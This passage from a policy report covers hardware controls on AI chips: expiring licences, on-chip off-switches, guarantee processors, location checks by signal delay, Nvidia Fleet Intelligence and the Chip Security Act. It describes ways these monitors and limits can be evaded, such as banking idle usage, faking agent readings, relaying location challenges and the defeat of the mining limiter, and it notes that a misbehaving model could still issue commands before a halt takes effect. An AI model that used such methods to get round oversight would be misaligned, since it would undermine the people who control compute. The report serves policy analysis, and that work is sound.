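| Halt | It stops at once and loses all work since the last checkpoint | 15,000 GPU-hours on average |

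Even an alarm about a single GPU can cost this much, because the other 9,999 have to wait for its results. If each GPU raised just one false alarm a year, the job would get about 27 a day, and halting for an hour each time would keep it stopped more than half the time. Petrie and Aarne (2025) therefore list rare false positives among their design goals in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They roughly guess that an extra cost of 1–2% would normally be a significant burden for developers, or 5% where regulation requires the hardware. Today's workload classifiers make far too many errors to halt jobs on their own, though they could send alerts.

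Slowing the chip down is a useful compromise when the evidence is uncertain. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose doing this through the memory system, using controls that no software can reach. In their simulations of an A100 running language models, cutting the main cache, a store of recently used data, to an eighth of its size slowed the main calculation in prompt reading by 80% but hardly affected text generation. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly mainly slowed text generation instead. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond.

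An 80% slowdown would stretch a 60-day training run to 300 days, giving investigators plenty of time. The same slowdown would do much less to stop an AI agent that needs only a few commands to delete a database.

### An operating licence that expires

The obvious way to stop a distant chip is to send it an order, but the chip's owner can block the message. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that runs out. O'Gara and colleagues describe the parts of such a system, which would work like this:

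1. A regulator signs a digital licence containing the chip's identity, a serial number and an amount of work.
2. The owner delivers the licence to the chip, over a network or on a memory stick.
3. The chip checks the signature, using a public key that the owner can't change. It rejects licences for other chips and licences it has already used.
4. A meter subtracts the chip's work from the allowance.
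5. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new licence.

The meter could count clock cycles, which are easy to track. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, a 30-day licence would allow about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ cycles. But Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner could secretly leave chips idle to save up usage. An owner who saved five months' worth could keep running the chips for five months after the regulator refused to renew the licence. A secure clock would prevent this, and regular usage reports would at least expose it.

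Licences are also a simple way to attach consequences to a monitor's log. The regulator could renew a licence only after receiving evidence that the chip had stayed within its operating limits, so the monitor would never have to determine whether to stop a job.

Ansari explains that in RAND's version, an unlicensed GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance, so a day's work would take 100 days. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent, requiring customers to buy licences to unlock certain processor functions. It shows that licensing works as a product, but Intel's customers have much less to gain from defeating it than a government with a secret AI programme would.

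*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier design that would add licensing through a firmware update. Petrie estimated that existing chips with fairly common security features could support this within a year. Two years later, Ansari still rated hardware-enforced licensing as needing research and development.

### The fixed set

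RAND's "fixed set" restricts fast communication to an authorised pod of chips. Someone first assembles the pod and records each chip's identity. The chips then check for altered firmware or added chips, and shut down if they find either.

The speed limit for traffic leaving the pod is hard to choose. An update to every weight of a trillion-parameter model takes 2 terabytes. If each of a pod's 64 chips can send 1 gigabyte per second, the pod needs about 31 seconds to send the update. This would be a serious delay after every training step, but a minor one for methods that exchange updates only once every few hundred steps. Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training while allowing other large-scale computing, and rated chip-level restrictions as speculative.

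Maintenance is another problem, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and a fixed set has to accept replacements without accepting unauthorised additions. O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative, the adjustable cap, in which each chip checks the identities of its partners and limits their number. A regulator can raise or lower the cap with a signed message. With either design, an operator might be able to connect pods through a few compromised chips, without defeating the protection on every chip.

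### The guarantee processor

The guarantee processor could enforce more complicated rules. Its designers call the processor and its sealed enclosure a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. In the strongest version, called an interlock, all the accelerator's data must pass through the processor, so the processor can block data as well as inspect it.

A limit on training compute shows how this could work:

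1. The accelerator starts with empty memory, and the guarantee processor sets its operation count to zero.
2. Data from other accelerators arrives with a list of the operations each chip has contributed so far.
3. The guarantee processor merges this list with its own, keeping the highest figure for each chip.
4. It adds the operations that its own accelerator performs.
5. If the total would exceed the limit, it blocks the work. Otherwise, it encrypts the results for approved recipients and attaches the updated list.

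Keeping a separate figure for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B's total would be 3,000, including A's 2,000. A would then add that 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate figures, A records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, giving the correct total of 3,000.

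Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity, and encrypting all traffic to its main memory would take 11%. Dedicated circuits could do this work. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority's result, so that no single faulty or compromised processor could halt the chip.

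The same hardware could enforce other rules, such as requiring a safety test during training or letting a model's weights move only to approved chips. To do so, however, the guarantee processor must be able to identify what the accelerator is computing. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take about 20 person-years to develop a language for describing AI workloads and a system for checking the descriptions.

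Even then, the processor couldn't determine who benefits from a job, and a developer could build a large system from several smaller models that each stay under the limit. Petrie and colleagues expect splitting the system this way to make it perform worse, so a lower limit could partly compensate for the workaround.

### Off-switches spread across the chip

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) explains how the security blocks scattered across a chip would enforce a licence. Each block controls a component the chip needs, such as an addition circuit or a switch that routes data.

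Each block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority signs the number and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance, then subtracts one for each operation it performs. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing operations and the chip's calculations fail. An old licence won't work because the random number changes each time.

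The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

This is a share of transistors, so it equals the share of the chip's area only if the blocks are as densely packed as the rest of the chip. It also leaves out the circuits that carry licences to the blocks.

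Running the system could be harder than fitting it on the chip. If each block needs one licence a day, a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 10 billion signatures a day, or about 116,000 per second. The authority therefore could not keep its signing key offline and use it only occasionally. Redundancy forces an attacker to defeat most of the blocks, but it also makes accidental failure more likely, because one broken block can spoil an honest user's calculations. If one block in a million failed each year, about 1% of chips would develop a fault annually.

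### Which designs have prototypes

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo, expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated any of these designs enforcing a limit on a data-centre AI chip.

| Design | What exists |
| --- | --- |
| Expiring licence | Commercial licensing of processor functions, but no known version for AI accelerators |
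| Fixed set | Fast links within pods, but no enforced limit outside them |
| Guarantee processor | A prototype that takes detailed power measurements, but none that controls an accelerator's data |
| Distributed off-switches | A circuit design on paper |
| Graded slowdown | Simulations |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | A concept |

Petrie and Aarne outlined a development programme costing $10–100 million for a working flexHEG. If manufacturers built the hardware into their chips, the new chips would displace older ones in frontier AI development an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturers started work. Replacing a server's network card with one containing the hardware could be quicker, but an attacker might find the card easier to disconnect.

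### When stopping is safe

Halting a training job is usually safe because nothing physical depends on its next step. The operator loses some work and time but can restart from the last checkpoint.

OpenAI already has procedures for enforcing limits. In August 2026, it said staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a flag was false. The rule covered reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models used tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it said a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

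If staff use the full 30 minutes, the decision takes about 50 times as long as the halt. In 35 seconds, a model generating 100 tokens per second could still produce 3,500 tokens, which could include many commands. The central halt is useful against a misbehaving model, but a regulator worried about OpenAI itself would still depend on the company to order it.

If a monitor switched off a car's driving computer, nobody would be steering, and a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour covers almost a kilometre in 35 seconds. Even a controlled stop can be dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway or on a level crossing. Something therefore has to keep driving the car until it reaches a safe place, even after the monitor detects that the main system is unreliable.

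### Runtime assurance

Engineers in aviation and robotics call their solution runtime assurance. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller, which might now be a neural network, normally runs the machine, with a simpler controller as a backup. Engineers have verified the simpler controller's behaviour, and a monitor switches control to it when the machine gets too close to its operating limits.

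The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still prevent a breach. For a vehicle approaching an obstacle, the minimum distance is:

d = v × t + v² / 2a

Here v is the vehicle's speed, t is the time before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. A car at 100 kilometres per hour (27.8 metres per second) with a half-second delay and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared needs 78 metres to stop. If a wet road halves the deceleration, it needs more than 140. The simple controller's guarantee therefore depends on assumptions such as the state of the road. If the monitor's calculation assumes a dry road, it may switch too late on a wet one, but always assuming a wet road causes unnecessary braking on dry ones.

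In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with a related system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in which a human pilot takes the place of the complex controller. When the system predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at the last moment, then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override it, and its designers ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. It has saved more than ten pilots' lives. ASTM International has published a runtime-assurance standard, F3269, for aircraft with functions too complex to certify in the usual way.

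This approach works best when a few measurements define danger and engineers know a reliable way to escape it. Both conditions may fail for an AI agent halfway through reorganising a company's files. Stopping the agent could leave the files in a worse state than letting it finish, and nobody has a verified simple program that could take over the task.

### Two commercial limits

Nvidia's hash-rate limiter is the closest commercial precedent for a chip that detects a forbidden workload and slows it down. In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the mining rate by about half. Nvidia wanted to leave more cards for gamers, and it sold miners a separate product. The driver, the chip and its firmware checked each other to prevent anyone from removing the limit.

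The following month, Nvidia accidentally released a driver without the limit and then withdrew the driver. It later added limiters to other cards, but by May 2022, mining software was running at full speed on them. In September 2022, Ethereum stopped using mining, and Nvidia removed the limit in a driver released the next month.

Cards remained scarce and expensive through 2021, though the shortage might have been worse without the limiter. The case is a warning for compliance monitoring because millions of owners had a financial reason to defeat the limiter, and a single workaround could spread to all of them. It is weaker evidence about how monitoring would fare under a treaty, where inspectors would visit data centres and operators would face penalties.

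For about a decade, the drone maker DJI used geofencing to keep its drones away from aircraft. Geofencing compares a drone's position with a map and can prevent flights near airports and other sensitive sites. Pilots with permission to fly in a restricted area could ask to unlock it, but having to ask could delay legitimate flights, including those of emergency services.

In January 2025, DJI replaced most of these blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, after similar changes in Europe the year before. DJI argued that the pilot should be responsible for the decision, and that authorities could now identify drones remotely. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that substantial evidence showed geofencing had improved safety.

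US aviation rules had never required DJI to include geofencing, so the company could use an update to remove the restriction from drones already in use. A manufacturer could remove a voluntary compliance monitor in the same way, however secure its hardware.

### Who signs the limits

*Resourced Authority: A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) places governance authority with whoever holds the key that signs the licences. That holder decides which chips may run, and whoever holds the firmware-update key can change the rules.

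Petrie and Aarne propose that a chip should accept an update only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. Forging an update then takes k stolen keys, and blocking one takes n − k + 1 refusals. If three of five signatures are required, both numbers are three. If all five parties must sign, forgery is harder, but any one party can block an update.

The choice matters more if updates expire. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that all major states should sign each change to the rules, and that each version should last about three months. Chips would then lock down if the states couldn't agree on the next version. A state that had secretly found a way around the limits could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's chips. A majority could prevent this by extending the existing version.

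A group of states might also abuse extensions by agreeing to stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for some of their own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key in a guarantee processor that numbers every signature, so that nobody can sign two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research. Ansari reports that nobody has built a prototype of multi-party control over training runs, and expects the strongest objection to remote shutdown to be political, because many states would not accept another state having the power to disable their chips.

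A softer alternative is for chips to revert to a baseline ruleset when their licence or rules expire. The baseline might permit small clusters and approved inference but not frontier training. This would make the power to withhold a signature less dangerous, but if the baseline had a loophole, nobody could reliably force owners to install a fix.

### Lost connections and stolen keys

A chip can check its licence without a network connection. *Resourced Authority* requires that nothing during inference depend on reaching the authority. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes renewing licences whenever a connection or physical delivery is available. A longer licence gives an honest operator more time to restore a lost connection, but it also delays the effect of refusing to renew a dishonest operator's licence.

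Petrie suggests licences lasting days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. But the blocks' allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a data centre that lost power and its network connection at the same time would stay off until it could reach the authority. For an isolated data centre, Petrie and Aarne suggest a one-way link that brings licences in and lets no data out. This wouldn't work with Petrie's main off-switch design, because each block must first send its random number to the authority. In a car, an expired licence should take effect only after the car has parked.

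The harm from a stolen key depends on what it signs. A thief with a licensing key could keep forbidden chips running, while a thief with an update key could install firmware that disables every machine that accepts it. Losing every copy of the licensing key can be as harmful as theft, because chips would stop permanently. Petrie therefore recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to sign.

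Using different keys for different batches of chips limits the damage further. If a million chips are divided into 100 equal batches, one stolen key affects 10,000. *Resourced Authority* adds a maximum fixed in the hardware that no licence can exceed, so a thief with a valid key couldn't authorise unlimited work. Petrie and colleagues also keep the mechanism that permanently disables a chip after tampering separate from the guarantee processor, with no way to trigger it remotely, so a stolen key might stop thousands of chips but couldn't destroy them.

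## What is already built into AI chips, and who controls it?

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have attestation and dozens of sensors, and Nvidia offers software that collects the readings from whole fleets. In November 2026 it made this software compulsory for some foreign customers. By early December, the US Congress was close to requiring a way to detect whether exported AI chips had been diverted.

### Shipped functions and proposals

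In April 2026, Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means a working prototype or product exists. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Mechanisms that require R&D are plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones are concepts without a clear route to a product. The table compares some of the ratings with the state of the technology in late 2026.

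| Function | What exists | Ansari's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-site inspection | Established practice | Currently deployable |
| Telling training from other work | Research classifiers that use standard GPU readings | Deployable with cooperative operators; near-term against disguises |
| Attestation of firmware | Ships in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs | Near-term using commercial hardware; R&D to resist a state |
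| Location check in software | Demonstrated on H100s | Near-term |
| Location check in tamper-resistant hardware | Proposal | R&D |
| Secure meter for operations | Proposal; existing counters are for debugging | R&D |
| Proof of how a developer trained a model | Research prototypes | R&D |
| Licence or off-switch enforced by the chip | Proposal | R&D |
| On-chip limit on traffic leaving a pod | Proposal | Speculative |
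| Approval of training runs by several parties | Concept | Speculative |

Several mechanisms have two ratings because they are much closer to ready when the operator is cooperative than when the operator is hostile. Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as secure metering and proof of training, are among the least mature.

### What Nvidia Fleet Intelligence collects

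Fleet Intelligence is a free service for organisations that own, run or rent Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The customer installs a small open-source program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia, and the customer views them on a dashboard. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, meaning that it doesn't change the server's settings.

Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* divides the data into two groups. The first describes the machine and includes each GPU's serial number and firmware version, the server's name and network addresses, and the time it last started. The agent collects these once, then again if they change. The second group is recurring measurements, such as clock speeds, temperature, power, memory use, hardware errors, and traffic between GPUs. Nvidia describes the monitoring as near real-time, but its list gives no sampling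 interval.

Most of the reasons Nvidia gives for collecting these data concern maintenance. A growing count of memory errors, for example, may mean that a GPU needs replacing. But the same data could support a compliance monitor. The list includes all nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses to detect training, though their classifier took them once a second.

The agent also records how often a GPU's tensor cores, the specialised units that do most AI arithmetic, are busy. It reports half-precision, double-precision and integer work separately. An auditor estimating training compute would learn much more from these figures than from the usual "GPU utilisation" figure, although a busy core isn't necessarily running at its peak rate.

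The agent's main weakness is that it is ordinary host software, so the operator can change its readings. The agent reports its own version number, but an altered agent could report the expected number. Publishing the source code lets customers check what the agent sends, but it also makes it easier for a dishonest customer to build a modified version.

Attestation is harder to fake because the GPU signs the evidence itself. Once a day, or on demand, Fleet Intelligence checks each GPU's firmware and configuration against Nvidia's reference values. It checks only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H100 and H200 also have attestation hardware, but Fleet Intelligence doesn't use it, so their reported identities depend on the agent. Even on newer GPUs, a successful check doesn't guarantee that the agent's readings of power or traffic are accurate.

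Fleet Intelligence therefore has some parts of a compliance monitor, but it isn't built into the chip. It compares readings with health thresholds and known-good configurations, not with regulator-approved limits. It also can't enforce anything. At its launch, Nvidia emphasised that the software could not disable GPUs or change their behaviour remotely, according to *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* (Jacobs).

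### From maintenance tool to export requirement

Nvidia announced the tool in December 2025 as an option for customers who wanted to manage large fleets. It could show where GPUs were running, but Jacobs thought it was unlikely to do much to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it. Nvidia made the tool generally available in May 2026.

Nvidia then tied commercial benefits to enrolment. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partners get preferred access to Nvidia's chips, so providers had a strong reason to enrol.

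On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to Congress that week about how the company's chips had reached China.

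The figure of 100,000 is hard to interpret as a measure of protection against smuggling. Nvidia's cloud alone runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Until recently most enrolment was also voluntary, and smugglers were presumably the customers least likely to enrol.

Nvidia has published few details about enforcement. It did not give a start date or say how it would establish location during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* noted that Nvidia also did not disclose penalties for customers who fail to comply. Nvidia could refuse to sell those customers more chips, but the chips they already had would keep running.

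It is also unclear how much of the evidence Nvidia will hold. According to the statement quoted in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*, the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits" (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency). TechRadar instead described a system that lets Nvidia verify them. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer before the new requirement. If that is still true, auditors may depend on records that customers choose to share.

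### Locating a chip by signal delay

GPS is a poor way to locate an accelerator, because its signals don't reliably get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. Most proposals instead time a message to the chip and back:

1. A landmark server, in a place the verifier knows, sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
3. The server checks the signature and records the total time.

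No signal can travel faster than light, so the chip's distance d from the server must satisfy:

d ≤ c × T / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and T is the round-trip time. A reply after one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, so the limit is about 100 kilometres if the signal travelled entirely by fibre.

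Suppose an exporter sends GPUs to Johor, Malaysia, and the verifier has a landmark server in nearby Singapore. The verifier wants to know whether the GPUs have moved to Shenzhen, China, about 2,600 kilometres away.

| Reply time | Greatest distance at light speed in vacuum | Greatest distance in fibre | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 milliseconds | 600 km | 400 km | No |
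| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Only if a faster link than fibre carried the signal |
| 30 milliseconds | 4,500 km | 3,000 km | Yes |

Radio and satellite links can carry signals at almost the full speed of light, so a cautious verifier would use the larger distance.

The check needs both the signature and the timing. If it measured only timing, a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Johor to answer in the chip's place. Requiring a signature means that computer has to forward the challenge to the chip in Shenzhen, unless someone has extracted the chip's key and put it in the Johor computer. The signature that comes back is genuine, but forwarding takes at least 17 milliseconds, and the delay exposes the smuggler.

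A slow reply is not evidence of smuggling, because congestion, indirect routes and the time the chip takes to sign all add delay. If signing takes 5 milliseconds and the verifier doesn't allow for it, its estimate of the chip's maximum distance grows by 750 kilometres. The verifier can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, since extra delay can make a chip seem farther away but never closer.

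With several landmarks, a verifier can narrow down the chip's location further, but usually not to a particular building. That precision is enough to enforce rules about which country a chip is in, while leaving the operator some privacy. The check also doesn't expose the data the chip is processing.

A chip's location does not reveal who is using it. A Chinese company could rent GPUs in Johor over the internet, and the GPUs would pass every location test. Enforcing the new US rules on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires evidence about a cloud provider's customers that a location check can't supply.

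The test also can't locate a chip that doesn't respond. In a typical smuggling operation, a shell company legally imports GPUs into a third country, relabels them and ships them to China, as Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The shell company then disappears, and its chips would probably stop responding. A single GPU may stop responding because it is broken, but officials would have reason to visit immediately if 10,000 did. Without regular checks, they might not discover the loss for months.

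The method should be cheap. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years, using several dozen landmarks. Transformer reports a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million annually. Even the higher estimate is small compared with the value of smuggled chips. A *Financial Times* investigation, also cited by Transformer, found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China illicitly in three months. The demonstration on H100s used ordinary cloud servers as landmarks, so a verifier may not need to buy many new servers.

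Fleet Intelligence may not use this method in its strongest form. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had developed software to estimate location from GPU telemetry and network delay. Nvidia's published list of collected data includes network addresses but no separate location field. An operator can easily disguise a network address by routing traffic through another country. If the audits rely on addresses, or on delays that the operator's own software reports, they will mostly catch customers who haven't taken care to hide their location.

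### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips, according to the Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025). In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0.

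The later text is much more flexible. The version offered for the House defence bill by Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The department could accept at least three kinds:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site;
- regular statements from a trusted company, such as a US-headquartered one, that it still controls the chips and can account for all of them;
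- location checks using a trusted landmark server.

The bill calls the second option "attestation", meaning a statement by a company, not a cryptographic report from a chip. If the department allowed this option, an exporter could comply without adding anything to its hardware or firmware.

Under this version, the department would report to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days and issue final ones within a year. It could require companies, after a reasonable time for repairs, to report chips whose location they can't confirm. It could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness. The rules would not apply to chips in the United States or to chips that manufacturers neither design nor market for AI data centres.

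Huizenga's text also states that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, geofencing or physical changes to hardware for location checks, but it does not prohibit the department from requiring them. The department would study stronger mechanisms two years after enactment and could later make them compulsory.

Enforcement would be modest at first. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version of the bill would require ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Ten people could review reports and follow up some alarms, but they couldn't regularly inspect data centres around the world.

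The bill was not yet law on 5 December 2026. The Senate had included it in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott became the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to put it in the final package. Her sources said the bill had changed little, but Congress still had to release the final text and pass it. If it became law at the end of December with the one-year deadline intact, the final rules would be due at the end of 2027.

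### Arguments over feasibility and cost

Supporters mainly want to stop smuggling. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Sponsors also argue that export rules could be more flexible, with sales allowed to more countries, if the government could check where the chips went. Huizenga's text asks the Commerce Department to consider such changes.

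The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill. In July 2025, it and other industry groups asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026, it called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026).

Foster, however, said that when he asked Nvidia's representatives about the technology, they told him privately that of course they could do it, but never put this in writing. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reported his remarks from an interview with *MIT Technology Review*. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster sponsors the bill, so his recollection is weak evidence by itself.

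Nvidia's decision in November is stronger evidence, because it would be hard to argue that locating chips is infeasible while requiring customers to install a tool that does it. The industry's objection still has some force when a chip's owner is trying to deceive the verifier, because nobody has shown that location checks work at scale against determined smugglers. But the amended bill also allows audits, which have been used and tested before.

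The commercial objection is harder to dismiss. The Townhall article, by a former congressman, compares the bill with a 1998 law that put American commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts so that they could sell them free of those rules. The author fears that customers will likewise choose Chinese chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

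Those sales came before any tracking requirement, so they aren't evidence that tracking drives customers away. They may reflect the export bans, or China's support for its own chipmakers. Location checks are also a much lighter burden than treating a product as a weapon. But the satellite case shows that customers may change suppliers to avoid American control, especially when they have an alternative.

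### Backdoors and kill switches

Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, apparently prompted in part by the proposed tracking law. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways to disable or enter them) and argued that building them in would be a mistake. It has also said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products," as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

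In a location check, the chip signs a number, which gives nobody access to its data or the power to stop it. The check therefore needs no kill switch or backdoor. The owner can see the request arrive and can refuse to answer. A Chinese official might still reasonably worry, because outsiders can't inspect most of the firmware that protects Nvidia's chips and so can't fully check the company's denial. Publishing the source code of the Fleet Intelligence agent doesn't solve this, since the agent runs above that firmware.

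Nvidia could in principle add a restriction later to a chip that has no kill switch today, because it holds the key that signs firmware updates, although owners could decline to install the update. The political pressure may also grow. Infobae reported that Foster planned to propose a stricter law in 2027, under which advanced processors would need a licence to operate. Foreign buyers can't infer from a promise about today's hardware what an American law might require of the next generation.

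### Privacy and trade secrets

A location check needs little more than a signed reply and a time. Fleet Intelligence collects far more, including how busy each GPU is and how much data it exchanges with neighbouring GPUs. These readings could show when a company starts a large training run. They could also help Nvidia judge how badly a customer needs more chips before they negotiate a price. Power and temperature readings can also reveal details of a model's design, as the attacks described earlier showed.

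An export regulator doesn't need most of this information. The simplest safeguard would be to let customers prove a chip's location without revealing its workload. Nvidia's agent lets customers inspect a sample of the data it would send, but they may have little power to refuse to share it once the tool is compulsory.

The government could also build up sensitive records, because Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department keep a register of each exported chip's location and current user. The department would also have to explain how companies should share information securely and how the rules would work in countries with strict data laws. For any stronger mechanisms added later, it would have to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. These are instructions to the people who will write the rules, so the protection will depend on what they write.

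Trusted execution environments can reduce the conflict between privacy and verification, but Ansari argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension.

### Power in the hands of one vendor or state

Control of Fleet Intelligence is divided, but Nvidia has most of it.

| Part of the system | Who controls it |
| --- | --- |
| Keys and firmware in the GPU | Nvidia |
| Agent on the server | The customer, who can inspect, alter or remove it |
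| Reference values and attestation service | Nvidia |
| Cloud service that stores the readings | Nvidia |
| Decision about who must enrol | Nvidia |
| Export audits | The US government |

Nvidia sells the chips, certifies that they are genuine and runs the service that records their condition. Lawmakers are also investigating whether Nvidia complied with export rules, so it has an interest in what the records show. An auditor could reduce its dependence on Nvidia by running its own landmark servers and checking the chips' signatures, but it would still need Nvidia to confirm which keys belong to real GPUs.

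If Nvidia could also stop the chips remotely, it could shut down a customer's business, or a government could order it to do so.

Ansari points out that a few chip-producing states, led by the United States, would hold similar power over everyone else. Established AI companies might also influence the rules to exclude competitors, and governments might use those rules to suppress academic or open-source research. Countries with little computing power of their own would have the least say. According to Ansari, even the designers of the guarantee processor think fully automatic compliance checking on the chip is unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as violating their sovereignty.

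The main proposed safeguard against control by a single state is to require signatures from several governments, as described earlier. Ansari contrasts remote shutdown with the powers of the IAEA, which works with states' consent and can't switch off their reactors. A location check is closer to the IAEA's approach, since it provides evidence and leaves people to decide how to respond.

The concentration of chip production also makes hardware monitoring possible, because a government can impose a requirement on most of the world's advanced chips only while a few companies make them. Ansari names three leading manufacturers, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. CNAS estimated that the stronger mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and according to Ansari they would need another four years to become widespread. If development started in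 January 2027, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and the beginning of 2035. By then, countries that object to American control may be able to buy competitive chips from China.

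## What do built-in recorders in vehicles and other regulated machines show?

Nvidia makes its chips, certifies them and keeps their records. Carmakers have been in much the same position for years. Lorries and emissions systems also have built-in monitors, and some of their owners have had an incentive to cheat.

| Recorder | Who installs it | Who can read it | Who might gain from a false or missing record |
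| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log of automated driving | Carmaker | Whoever national law allows, through a standard connection | Carmaker or driver, after a crash |
| Detailed crash data from driver assistance | Carmaker | Mainly the carmaker | Carmaker or driver, after a crash |
| Emissions diagnostics | Carmaker | Anyone with a cheap code reader | Carmaker seeking approval; owner avoiding repairs |
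| Digital tachograph | Vehicle maker, with calibration by a licensed workshop | Driver, employer, workshop and police | Driver and employer |
| Performance records of medical AI | Device maker or hospital | Device maker or hospital | Whoever would have to fix or replace the device |

### The log in an automated car

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) was the first UN regulation for cars that drive themselves for extended periods. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the system controls both steering and speed. Each car must have a data storage system for automated driving, which logs every change in who is in control. The events include:

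- the driver switching the system on or off, or overriding it;
- the system asking the driver to take over, and why;
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre;
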